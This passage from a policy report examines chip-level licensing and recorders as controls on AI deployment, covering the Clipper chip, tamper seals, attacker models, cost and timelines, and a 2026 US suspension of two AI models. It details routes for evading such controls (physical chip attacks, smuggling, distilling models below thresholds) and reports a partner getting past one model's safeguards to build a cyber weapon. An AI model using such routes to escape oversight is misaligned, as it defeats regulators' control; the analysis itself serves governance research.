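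Even this limited information would be valuable on a power grid, because investigators could find out whether the AI or a person had been controlling the batteries during a blackout, and which version of the model was running.

Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the highest permitted speed from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour and allowed automatic lane changes. They took effect on 4 January 2023, according to the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the negotiators also discussed what data the recorder should add to cover lane changes.

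UN negotiators have also been drafting a much broader regulation for automated driving, which was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft still requires a recorder but relies mainly on other evidence. A carmaker would need an audited safety management system, a safety case and test results, and would have to monitor its vehicles after sale and report problems. The recorder would supply some of the data for that monitoring. This approach suits complex AI better than relying on hardware alone, because a record of failures is useful only if someone has to act on it.

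There is little evidence so far on whether owners would tamper with these recorders. Few carmakers have sold vehicles approved under Regulation No 157, and owners have little reason to disable the recorder because the automated system will not start without it.

### A chip that nobody had to buy

The Clipper chip also came from a government, but Americans could refuse it. In 1992, AT&T was preparing to sell a device that would encrypt phone calls, and the FBI feared that criminals would use it to make wiretaps useless. The Clinton administration announced Clipper in April 1993 as a compromise. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip to give callers strong encryption while letting police with legal authority listen in.

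Each chip had its own 80-bit secret key, and the government kept a copy in two parts, one at NIST and the other at an office in the Treasury. This arrangement was called key escrow. The police needed both parts to decrypt a suspect's calls. Each part was 80 bits long and revealed nothing by itself, so a corrupt official with one part would still have 2<sup>80</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, possible keys to try.

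Civil liberties groups objected that the two agencies could misuse the keys or lose them to a thief. Cryptographers objected that the NSA had kept the encryption method secret, so independent experts couldn't check it properly. Technology companies doubted that foreign customers would buy products that the US government could unlock. Almost all of the several hundred public comments on the proposed standard opposed it, but the government adopted it for voluntary use in February 1994.

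Later that year, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published details of a flaw that could let users keep the chip's encryption while defeating the escrow. The finding embarrassed the government, but Clipper would probably have failed anyway. Private buyers did not have to use the chip and gained nothing from the escrow. They could get encryption without escrow elsewhere, including from free software such as PGP. The government bought thousands of Clipper phone devices, but few others did, and by 1996 the chip was effectively defunct.

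The government had encouraged companies to use Clipper by promising easier export approval for products that contained it. CNAS proposed a similar bargain for AI chips in 2024. It may work better this time because a company that dislikes the lock on an AI chip can't download a replacement, whereas people could download other encryption software instead of using Clipper. That advantage depends on the locked chips staying well ahead of the alternatives, including Chinese ones.

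### Which features went with success

The number of makers doesn't explain why Clipper failed and the other devices survived. One firm manufactured the Clipper chip and another programmed it, but the tachograph has had few makers too. Frost & Sullivan's *European digital tachograph market to receive impetus* calls the European market a "virtual duopoly". The table compares the four devices.

| | Tachograph | German till module | Automated driving recorder | Clipper chip |
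|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Enforce limits on driving time | Prevent businesses from deleting sales | Show when the automated system was driving | Encrypt calls but allow wiretaps |
| Compulsory? | Yes, in most lorries | Yes, in electronic tills | Yes, in approved vehicles | No |
| Makers | Dominated by two | Several | Carmakers and their suppliers | One manufacturer and one programmer |
| Inspection | Roadside, company and workshop checks | Unannounced visits and tax audits | Before approval; investigators can read the data later | None planned for users |
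| Owner's interest | Some gain by driving longer | Some gain by hiding sales | The automated system won't start without it | Nothing to gain from escrow |
| Keys | European and national authorities certify keys; each device signs its records | Each module has its own signing key | No central key authority | Two government agencies held parts of every key |
| If the device fails | The lorry still runs | The business can still sell | A person has to drive | The phone device can't encrypt calls |

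Making the device compulsory seems to matter most. The three devices that lasted were all required, at least for people who wanted to use the equipment. The requirement gave makers a reliable market and meant that honest firms didn't bear a cost their competitors could avoid. The weak point was equipment the rule didn't cover, such as the German cash box.

The successful devices also have narrow jobs. A tachograph records hours and a till module signs sales, so a laboratory can test each one thoroughly. Neither has to show that the driver is careful or the café's food is safe. A chip licence's job is also narrow, but people may expect it to do the much larger job of guaranteeing that the AI is safe.

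Inspectors are still needed even with certified hardware. They find broken seals, unrecorded sales and drivers without cards, and the authorities use these findings to decide what to redesign.

The three surviving devices mostly produce evidence, and people decide on the punishment. None of them gives the authorities a key that can stop the machine or listen in on its owner. Clipper required buyers to trust two agencies with the keys to their private conversations. A chip licence would instead require owners to trust whoever held the signing key with the power to stop their work.

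Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially since the three successes share several of them. Still, Regulation No 157 shows that a technical lock can be acceptable when losing the device doesn't leave people helpless. A grid regulator could do the same by letting the AI control the batteries only while a certified recorder was working. If the recorder failed, the simple backup controller would take over and keep the power on.

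## How secure must the chips be, and which systems would the rule miss?

How secure a chip's lock must be depends on who wants to defeat it and how many chips they would need to alter. Some lorry drivers still cheat the tachographs that record their driving hours, even after twenty years of redesigns, and an AI company would have more money at stake and better engineers. Even a perfect lock would miss much high-stakes AI, because cars, scanners and plant controllers often run on processors that most of the proposals do not cover.

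### Who would try to break the lock?

Ansari argues that calling a chip "tamper-proof" means little without specifying the attacker, and describes three.

Commercial firms that cheat would do so to avoid paying for a licence or reporting what they do. They would mostly look for flaws in the firmware or the licence check, or disguise one kind of work as another. Signed firmware that the chip checks properly at start-up can stop much of this, and the H100 already has it. The grid company would be in this group if it ever cheated.

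Well-funded groups outside government, based in countries that tolerate them, could also attack chips physically, though probably only selected ones. Ansari doubts that Petrie's scattered security blocks leave enough room for defences against this. Each block has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 per cent. Smartcards and payment terminals need much extra circuitry to resist physical attack. If similar circuitry tripled the size of every block, the blocks would still take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip, so there seems to be enough room. The design work is the larger obstacle, and as of April 2026 nobody had made such a chip or tested one against a physical attack.

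States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits, but Ansari considers it implausibly expensive, even for a state, to do this to thousands of chips one at a time. A state that interfered with the design or the factory would be more dangerous, because it would put the same hidden weakness into a whole production run.

Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated current trusted execution environments, and makers generally don't claim that these environments withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Cloud customers can accept this risk if they trust the company running the data centre, but a regulator can't trust a chip's owner in the same way, because the owner has physical access to the chip and may want to evade the licence.

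### When a broken seal is enough

Petrie and Aarne argue that a chip doesn't have to withstand every attack, as long as cheating costs most potential cheats more than they would gain. They expect a company under domestic regulation to cheat only if it thinks nobody will find out. An employee might report the scheme, so the company would have to confine it to a few trusted people. It would also have to alter few enough chips that it could plausibly tell an inspector those chips had gone missing.

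Tamper-evident hardware works well against such a company. Ansari compares it to the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors use records, cameras and visits so that they are likely to discover a country diverting nuclear material, though they can't physically stop it.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and has tampered with 100 of them. An inspector picks 50 at random and checks their seals. Each has a 99 per cent chance of being untouched, so the chance that the inspector finds nothing is about

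0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.6.

The inspector would have to check about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one broken seal. If the company had tampered with only ten chips, the inspector would have to check about 2,600 for the same chance. Random checks therefore work well against a company that alters thousands of chips for a large training run, but poorly against one that runs an unapproved model on ten. In a small control room, the inspector can check every chip.

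Seals work only if inspectors can see when one has been broken. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, and suggest using several types together with the cameras that data centres already have. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to tell repairs from tampering if technicians had to open sealed enclosures often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. Sealing in a few spare chips could allow an enclosure to stay closed after a fault.

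Seals work only against an owner who cares about getting caught. A government that abandoned a treaty could break every seal openly and assign thousands of experts to removing the locks. FlexHEG's self-disabling enclosure is meant to prevent this. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest physical security rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public report of anyone breaking them. They still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single Nvidia B200.

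An electricity company that openly broke its chips' seals would lose its permission to operate, so its regulator can probably accept tamper-evident chips. The difficulty of attacking chips one by one protects a deployment rule less than it protects a limit on large training runs. Evading a training limit means unlocking thousands of chips, but a thief needs only a few dozen to run a stolen model.

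### Does the lock make the chip less safe?

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects that a compulsory lock would create a new weakness in every chip that had one. It calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Today, an attacker who wanted to stop the AI chips in a hundred hospitals would have to find a way into each hospital. If one authority controlled all the chips, attacking that authority might be enough.

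The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that opposes encryption backdoors, makes a similar case against the Chip Security Act. It points out that American and allied governments, hospitals and infrastructure companies would use the same chips as everyone else, and that people could die if a chip stopped in a system with no safe fallback. Petrie and Aarne accept part of this argument. They warn that a state might plant a weakness in the guarantee processor and use it for sabotage, either by stopping the chips or by introducing errors too subtle to notice quickly.

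Supporters of the Act reply that the chips already have most of what a location check needs. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues that modern graphics processors can prove their configuration to a remote party and that operators already manage them through authenticated channels. A location check would be a software update that used those channels, and prototypes already run on H100s. Nvidia's conduct supports this argument. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company has pitched its Fleet Intelligence tool as a way to monitor the health of chips and verify their integrity cryptographically. Nvidia's chips also accept firmware that carries the right signature, so whoever holds the signing key already has great power over them.

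This reply is good for location checks but weaker for chip licences. The Action Fund says location software couldn't disable a chip or slow it down. A licence check has to be able to do that, so even a faultless one gives an attacker something new to exploit.

How much damage an attacker could do depends on the design. Petrie's scheme has no "off" signal, so someone who stole the signing key could keep unlicensed chips running but couldn't use the key to stop licensed ones. To stop those, an attacker would have to block renewals until the chips' allowances ran out, perhaps by disabling the authority's servers. If the authority renewed thirty-day licences several days early, it would have those days to recover, whereas with daily licences a one-day outage could stop every chip. FlexHEG is more exposed to attacks that stop chips, because anyone who gained control of its updates could give the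 guarantee processors new rules that blocked their owners' work.

Nvidia's parking-brake comparison therefore fits a remote kill switch better than an expiring licence. But the objection still matters for a power grid, where a blocked renewal would harm the operator whether an attack or an ordinary fault caused it.

### Firmware has to outlast its certificate

A laboratory can test a lock only against the attacks it knows about, and in 2026 AI made new flaws much easier to find. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly people discovered and exploited flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reported that monthly disclosures of flaws had doubled that year. Half of the flaws that AI discovered would let an attacker run code remotely on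 someone else's machine.

A regulator that relied on a server to report which AI model it had loaded would also be relying on Secure Boot, the check that lets a machine start only with approved software. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project on which most server firmware is based. The AI company found the flaw with an internal research model. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google's AI found it independently, and an attacker could use it to bypass Secure Boot. The flaw is in the server's firmware rather than the AI chip's.

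Human reviewers had missed the flaw for 18 years, longer than most AI chips will stay in service. Two companies' AI models then found it independently, so attackers with comparable models might have found it too. Anthropic warned that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. A certificate a laboratory issued in October would have been out of date by December, through no fault of the laboratory or the owner.

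A regulator could make owners install fixes by refusing to renew the licence of any chip with old firmware. But if it did this before the manufacturer had delivered the fix, every law-abiding operator would lose the use of its chips at once. The regulator would need to allow a grace period, and operators would need to take other precautions until the fix arrived, such as disconnecting the machine from outside networks.

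Building the lock into the chip's circuits avoids flaws in updatable firmware but makes any mistake permanent. Ansari notes that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes unsafe, the hardware must be replaced. A future quantum computer could forge the main type of signature that Petrie's blocks check. His plan to mix several types of block would help unless an attacker could also defeat enough of the others.

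Chipmakers can also use AI to look for flaws before manufacturing a chip. The code that checks a licence is short enough to verify mathematically, and Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have done this for some of the security logic in its chips. New chips will therefore probably become more secure, while old ones become harder to protect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that security teams already struggle with products that their makers no longer support.

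### One system in four

Most of the designs, like the Chip Security Act, cover only data-centre chips. Yet Nvidia says its processors are also used in CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems and self-driving cars. Plant controllers and pumps often use much simpler processors from many other manufacturers.

The table applies a rule for data-centre AI chips to four systems.

| System | Where the AI runs | Would the rule reach it? | Who could check it anyway? |
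|---|---|---|---|
| A grid model on rented cloud | Data-centre chips | Yes | The electricity regulator and the cloud provider |
| A hospital scanner | A processor in the scanner | No, unless the hospital sends the scans to a data centre for analysis | The medical device regulator and the hospital |
| A robotaxi | Computers in the car | No, although it would reach the chips that trained the driving model | The vehicle authority and the operator |
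| An open model on a workstation | An ordinary graphics card | No | Nobody, unless the user already needs permission for the work |

The rule clearly reaches only the grid model, which the cloud provider could cut off anyway. It misses the scanner and the robotaxi, both of which can injure people directly.

Lawmakers could extend the rule to embedded chips, but these are often less secure. Ansari warns that protections that work in a data centre may not work elsewhere, and cites tests that keep finding flaws in the protected areas of embedded processors. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reported that AI had exposed continuing weaknesses in the connected devices that critical infrastructure relies on. Extending the rule would also lose the narrow targeting that makes data-centre AI chips attractive to regulate.

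Still, a small chip can be secure if its maker is willing to pay for it, as with payment cards. Scanners and cars already need approval before sale, so their regulators could require a hardened processor as part of that approval. They would have to tailor the rule to each type of machine. A robotaxi whose licence expired on a motorway would need to finish its journey or park safely, and a scanner should at least complete the scan in progress.

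The workstation is harder to cover because the rule would have to include graphics cards that people buy for games and design work. Ansari cites Puri's warning that lowering compute thresholds far enough to block attacks from miniature AI systems would disrupt a great deal of harmless academic and business use. Anyone who objected to the lock could also keep using an older card.

### Old chips, foreign chips and smaller models

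Gomes accepts that data-centre chips sold before the rule began would also remain in use for years with few or none of the protections. This would weaken a rule on training less than a rule on deployment, because old chips soon become too slow to compete in training the most capable models but can still run finished ones, though more slowly.

Smuggled chips add to the total. The Action Fund estimates that 140,000 were smuggled to China in 2024. If one copy of a large model needs 40 chips, that is enough for 3,500 copies.

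Other chips come from makers outside Western governments' control. Ansari cites conflicting assessments of China's chip industry. One places it generations behind in key parts of manufacturing, while another finds that its latest chips approach recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire because the rival country develops its own chips faster. Compulsory locks could have a similar effect if foreign buyers saw American chips as unreliable.

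Foreign chips leave a serious gap in any worldwide limit on training. They matter less for a domestic rule about hospitals, because the government can forbid hospitals from using any chip without an approved lock, whoever made it. Foreign manufacturers could then decide whether to add the lock so they could sell to those hospitals.

Models that need less compute weaken the rule even if nobody breaks a lock. A developer can train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below a legal threshold. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it. The number of chips needed to run a model may also fall. Suppose a balancing model needs 32 data-centre chips, and the computation needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Aguirre gives for training image-recognition systems.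 The company could then run an equally good model on a single chip in under four years. It might move the model to an exempt industrial computer just to save money.

In the economic model in Sytsma's (2026) RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, more people find a capability worth acquiring as the cost of reproducing it falls. The authorities then have more people to watch, even if the law stays the same. Controls on chips and cloud access delay the capability's spread but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma recommends using that time to restrict access to whatever else a person needs to cause harm with the AI. For a biological attack, that might mean controlling who can order synthetic DNA.

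### Operators with something to lose

Sytsma also favours enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of people to monitor rises. Hospitals and utilities suit this approach because regulators already have a list of them and can withdraw their other licences. A regulator doesn't have to detect their AI from its power consumption or count its FLOP. If the rule covers any AI that dispatches electricity, it still applies even when the model becomes compact enough to run on one small computer.

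A rule on training has no such list to start from. Developers can split a training run between cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents.

Known companies do cheat, however. Petrie and Aarne mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped alter cars to cheat emissions tests. A utility could deceive its inspectors too, but it has less to gain than a company selling millions of cars, and a blackout would bring investigators into the control room.

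Evasion weakens a deployment rule less than it weakens a training rule, provided that the deployment rule covers a use and not just a type of chip. A deployment rule does little to stop a criminal with a stolen model and a few old processors, whereas a training rule might have prevented the model from being built. For utilities, the rule's success depends little on the chip's lock. An electricity regulator could require approval for the balancing system whatever processor it runs on, including an embedded one, and require certified chips only at companies that inspectors can't visit often enough.

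## What would it cost, and how long would it take?

The main costs of tying AI to certified chips would fall on chipmakers, who would design and build the hardware; suppliers, who would have each AI system certified; and a public authority, which would issue the licences. Operators would also lose some of the hardware's performance. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues listed cost, operational impact and lead time among the questions that still needed research. Engineers have since measured the performance loss fairly well, but for the three costs there are still only rough estimates or comparisons with other industries.

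### A small part of an expensive chip

The 10,000 security blocks in Petrie's design would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100, mostly for the circuits that check signatures.

Aguirre puts the price of 100 Nvidia B200 chips at $5 million, or about $50,000 each. If the lock raised a chip's price in proportion to the space it took up, it would add $250. That is probably an overestimate, because the silicon accounts for only part of the price. Even if adding the protection against physical attack that Ansari finds missing tripled the size of every block, the lock would add only $750 by the same method.

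Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group would need between $10 million and $100 million to develop a working version of FlexHEG, the second processor that would enforce rules on an AI chip. They allow 2 to 10 person-years for adapting tamper-evident enclosures to data centres and 10 to 40 for designing the processor. Spread over a million chips, $100 million is $100 per chip. The estimate comes from the design's advocates, though, and it leaves out what chipmakers would spend to fit the processor into their products.

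They also guess at how much extra cost AI developers would accept: 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent if a company's leaders strongly supported the scheme. Sealed enclosures could quickly use up the lowest of these budgets. For example, adding two spares to a sealed rack of 72 processors would increase the processor count by 2.8 per cent.

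Location checks need no new circuits. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that a software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher estimate from the same institute, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimate of under $1 million assumes only several dozen servers, and a demonstration on H100s used rented cloud servers, which suggests that new ones may be unnecessary. At the highest estimate, a system covering a million chips would cost $12.50 per chip each year.

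Some engineers expect much larger bills. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes one who predicts "huge costs", higher power consumption and shorter battery life. That warning is about devices that work out their location by mapping Wi-Fi hotspots or stop working in forbidden areas, so it has little bearing on a data-centre chip that replies to a timed message. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, expected companies to spend less than $214 million a year complying with the Chip Security Act. That sum is a legal threshold for reporting costs to Congress, so the true cost could be far lower.

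### How much work a protected chip loses

An expiring licence should barely slow a chip down. The chip checks a signature only occasionally, and Petrie would put the blocks in parts of the circuit where a small delay doesn't affect the chip's speed. The chip slows down more if a regulator also wants proof of which model is running. Nvidia's chips can provide that proof in their confidential computing mode, which encrypts data travelling to and from the chip.

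Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models on one H100 with the protection on and off. Protection reduced the chip's text output by 15.0 per cent with the smaller model and 17.5 per cent with the larger. The researchers report drops of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divided by the protected chip's output. Their figures are more useful to a buyer because they show how much extra hardware would make up the loss. The researchers advise reserving 15 to 25 per cent more capacity. They ran the tests with Secure Boot switched off, so a regulator's preferred set-up might perform differently.

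The performance loss can be much smaller on the newer B200. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine and found a loss of 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software. With standard software, one model's performance fell by 34 to 39 per cent.

Much of the difference comes from how often the machine's main processor hands a task to the AI chip. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to each handover. In one test, the software made about 185 handovers for every step of text generation, which added

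185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

to a step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds. Output fell by a third. Bundling the tasks so that the processor hands them over together removes most of this cost. In the researchers' simplified test, bundling cut the protected chip's extra time per step from 141 per cent to 4 per cent.

For a company that wants to keep the output of 10,000 unprotected chips, the measurements translate into these purchases:

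| Test | Output lost | Extra chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, smaller model | 15.0% | About 1,800 |
| One H100, larger model | 17.5% | About 2,100 |
| B200s running models, well configured | 1–3% | About 100–310 |
| One B200 with standard software | 34–39% | About 5,200–6,400 |
| Eight B200s training a model | 10–13% | About 1,100–1,500 |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in low figures. Nvidia's own tests found a similar range, but Nvidia has the same interest. Asad and Grunseid publish both good and bad results and explain how to reproduce them. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or how much protection delays start-up. They also found that protected mode switches off some tools engineers use to time and debug programs, so maintenance could take longer.

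No comparable measurements exist for FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne offer a rough calculation for the encryption alone. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours and perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. If encrypting each byte takes 75 operations, the share of the chip's capacity needed is

900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3.4 per cent.

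Encrypting everything the chip sends to its memory would add an overhead of about 11 per cent, though dedicated circuits could do the encryption more efficiently. That estimate excludes the time a second processor would spend inspecting the data and deciding whether to allow the work, which could be the larger overhead.

### Four months to approve a four-week-old model

The cost of certifying an AI system has to be inferred from the cost of certifying other products. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA's standard fee was about $26,000 for a medical device similar to one already on sale and about $579,000 for full approval of a high-risk device. The agency aims to decide applications of the first kind in about four months on average and the second in nine to ten. The maker also pays for the trials and tests that produce the evidence, and these can cost far more than the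 fee.

European estimates are lower because suppliers of most high-risk AI will check their own systems. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of 5 to 9 per cent of the system's price. A supporting study estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. A large supplier could spread that cost over many products, but a start-up might have only one. These were forecasts for an early draft of the law, and nobody can yet compare them with actual spending.

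Aviation would be the most demanding comparison, but manufacturers rarely publish how much certification added to a project, and most of the percentages quoted come from consultants who sell certification services. The seL4 operating-system core is a better-documented example of high-assurance software. Its developers spent about two person-years designing and writing 8,700 lines of code, then about 20 person-years proving the code correct. That ratio should be far lower today with AI writing the proofs.

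Delay may matter more than fees. In the autumn of 2026, leading AI developers were releasing new models every few weeks. Suppose a supplier finishes a new version every four weeks and each review takes sixteen weeks. If the regulator reviews every version in parallel, it has four under review at any time, and the version in use is four behind the newest. If it reviews one at a time, it approves about three a year, and each is sixteen weeks old when it enters service and thirty-two weeks old when its successor replaces it.

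The grid company might accept a thirty-two-week-old language model for explaining its decisions to staff, but not demand forecasts that old, and it couldn't safely wait sixteen weeks for a security fix. An approved plan for routine changes, like those the FDA accepts, would avoid most of these reviews. The supplier would still have to run the agreed tests on every version, so the plan would save much more time than money.

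### What would a licensing authority cost to run?

Software can sign licences cheaply, so most of an authority's budget would go on experts and secure computer systems. Two estimates for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, indicate the scale of these costs. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects that letting the bureau hire up to 25 experts would cost $45 million over 2026 to 2031, or about $10 million in a full year. CBO's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026) estimates that modernising the bureau's computer systems would cost $99 million over the same period.

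A chip authority of that size would cost about $30 million a year. If it covered a million chips, a yearly fee of $30 per chip would pay for it. But neither estimate includes the guarded sites, backup servers and round-the-clock staff that an authority would need if a missed renewal could stop a hospital's chips.

Reviewing AI systems would soon cost more than licensing chips. If each review took one expert three months, 25 experts could complete 100 a year. The United States has roughly 3,000 electricity utilities. If a tenth of them each submitted one system a year, the authority would need 75 experts for electricity alone, which would cost about $30 million a year.

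The table applies these figures to the grid company, assuming it uses one server with eight B200s, and to an AI company with 10,000 B200s. It also assumes a 3 per cent slowdown, which each company makes up for by buying more chips.

| Cost | Who pays first | Grid company | AI company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock circuits | The chipmaker, who would pass it on to buyers | Up to $2,000 | Up to $2.5 million | A designer's estimate for a chip nobody has built |
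| Lost performance | The operator | About $12,000 | About $15 million | Good measurements of attestation, none of FlexHEG |
| Certifying one system | The supplier | From about €9,000 to more than $579,000 | The same for each system | An early forecast and fees for other products |
| Running the authority | Taxpayers, or operators through fees | About $240 a year | About $300,000 a year | Budgets for a different kind of agency |

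Lost performance is the AI company's largest cost unless the company has many systems to certify. Certification could cost the grid company more than its $400,000 server, while the lock adds almost nothing. A regulator that wanted to reduce the burden on utilities should therefore focus on simplifying reviews rather than finding a cheaper lock.

### Years to build, and more years to replace

CNAS, a think tank, estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and its full study allowed another four years for widespread use. Ansari adds the two together. Work that began in January 2027 would then finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

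Petrie and Aarne reach a similar answer using a different method. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs. They then estimate another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the old chips stop mattering for the most advanced AI, based on Epoch AI's data on how quickly new generations of Nvidia chips overtake old ones. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030, but no integrated version can now meet that date.

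Ansari's readiness ratings show which parts are furthest behind. The ratings adapt a scale that engineers use for new technology.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Inspections; cloud providers cutting off customers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software; attestation based on existing commercial chips |
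| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering; off-switches; chip-enforced licences; FlexHEG |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

Some of these ratings are already too cautious. In April 2026, Ansari put attestation of AI workloads in the third group, partly because protected mode did not yet work across several AI chips. By June, Asad and Grunseid were measuring protected mode on eight chips at once. A chip licence depends on both off-switches and metering, and neither has made similar visible progress.

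Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for the five and a half years before the locks were in wide use, the largest training runs would become about 2,000 times bigger. Electricity supply may slow the growth before then. AI may shorten the design work on the locks, but factories would still have to make the chips and companies would still have to replace their old ones. A lock that arrives in 2032 is little help to a campaigner who fears superintelligence within a few years, and inspections or rules for cloud companies would be needed until then.

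The grid regulator could require the company to buy new chips as soon as they went on sale, without waiting for chips to be replaced worldwide. That removes the replacement period and leaves a wait of one to four years. A firmware lock might take less time, and attestation is available now.

### Features that buyers already want

Customers already pay for much of the same technology, which is a good reason to think the cost is worth bearing. An AI developer wants to stop thieves from copying its model, and a hospital wants to stop a cloud provider from reading its patients' scans. Both need signed firmware, protected memory and attestation. CNAS argues that research on securing chips for governance would also help developers protect their models, because the attackers are largely the same. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper-resistant enclosures commercially for this purpose.

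Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla Anonym, say confidential computing is becoming a practical requirement for sensitive AI work. If a hospital has already accepted the slowdown from confidential computing to protect its patients' data, a regulator's request for a signed statement from the same chip slows the work almost no further. Only the cost of the extra parts, mainly the licence check and the authority, should then be attributed to the regulation.

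Customers also have no reason to want those extra parts. Protected memory secures the owner's work against other people, but a licence check can lock the owner out. Given Intel's experience with paid locks, chipmakers can't assume that customers who want security will also accept the lock.

Access to foreign markets could give chipmakers the incentive they lack. CNAS suggests that the US government could normally approve exports to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam when a chip has secure location checks, and normally refuse them when it doesn't. A chipmaker that sold 20,000 extra B200s as a result would earn about $1 billion, many times the highest estimate of what FlexHEG would cost to develop. The incentive would disappear if the government relaxed its export controls anyway, and some foreign buyers might choose a Chinese chip to avoid the built-in restrictions.

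### When would the benefits exceed the cost?

Suppose the whole scheme costs the grid company $200,000 a year and a regional blackout would cost the public $1 billion. The scheme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a blackout by

200,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0002,

or one in 5,000 each year. That looks like an easy target. But if lost renewals and faulty checks raise the chance of a blackout by more than the scheme lowers it, the company pays $200,000 to make the grid more dangerous. Nobody has run a licensing system on working AI chips for long enough to know how often it would stop them by mistake.

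A proper study would therefore need a trial that counted false stops, preferably on machines where a stop did no harm. It would need to compare the lock with cheaper measures, including inspections and the separate shutdown device, and credit the lock only with preventing accidents that those measures would miss. It would also need prices from chipmakers, the value of improvements that reviews delayed, and the effect on small suppliers that can't spread the fixed costs.

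The cost analysis that the Chip Security Act would require could supply a small part of this. But the mechanisms in the amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) are meant to detect smuggling, so the Commerce Department could complete the analysis without estimating whether a lock would prevent any blackouts.

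## Who would hold the power to refuse or withdraw a licence?

Even a cheap and reliable licensing system would let whoever holds the signing key stop other people's machines. If licences expire, the key holder can do this by not signing a renewal. A government could use that power against a rival company, a critic or a foreign hospital, and a careless official could do the same damage by accident.

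### Two models switched off on a Friday evening

No government has licensed AI chips in this way yet, but the United States withdrew permission for two AI models in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a Commerce Department letter of 12 June that ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein, a law professor, believes the department used a type of export-control letter that takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.

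David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details, that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. The company was also fighting the Pentagon in court, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Because the government hadn't published its grounds, outsiders couldn't rule out that it was punishing a critic, though these facts don't prove that it was.

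The department lifted the controls on 30 June after private negotiations. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, observes that the department never published a standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied it. The Transformer opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* adds that nobody could contest the order's scope and that no independent body reviewed it.

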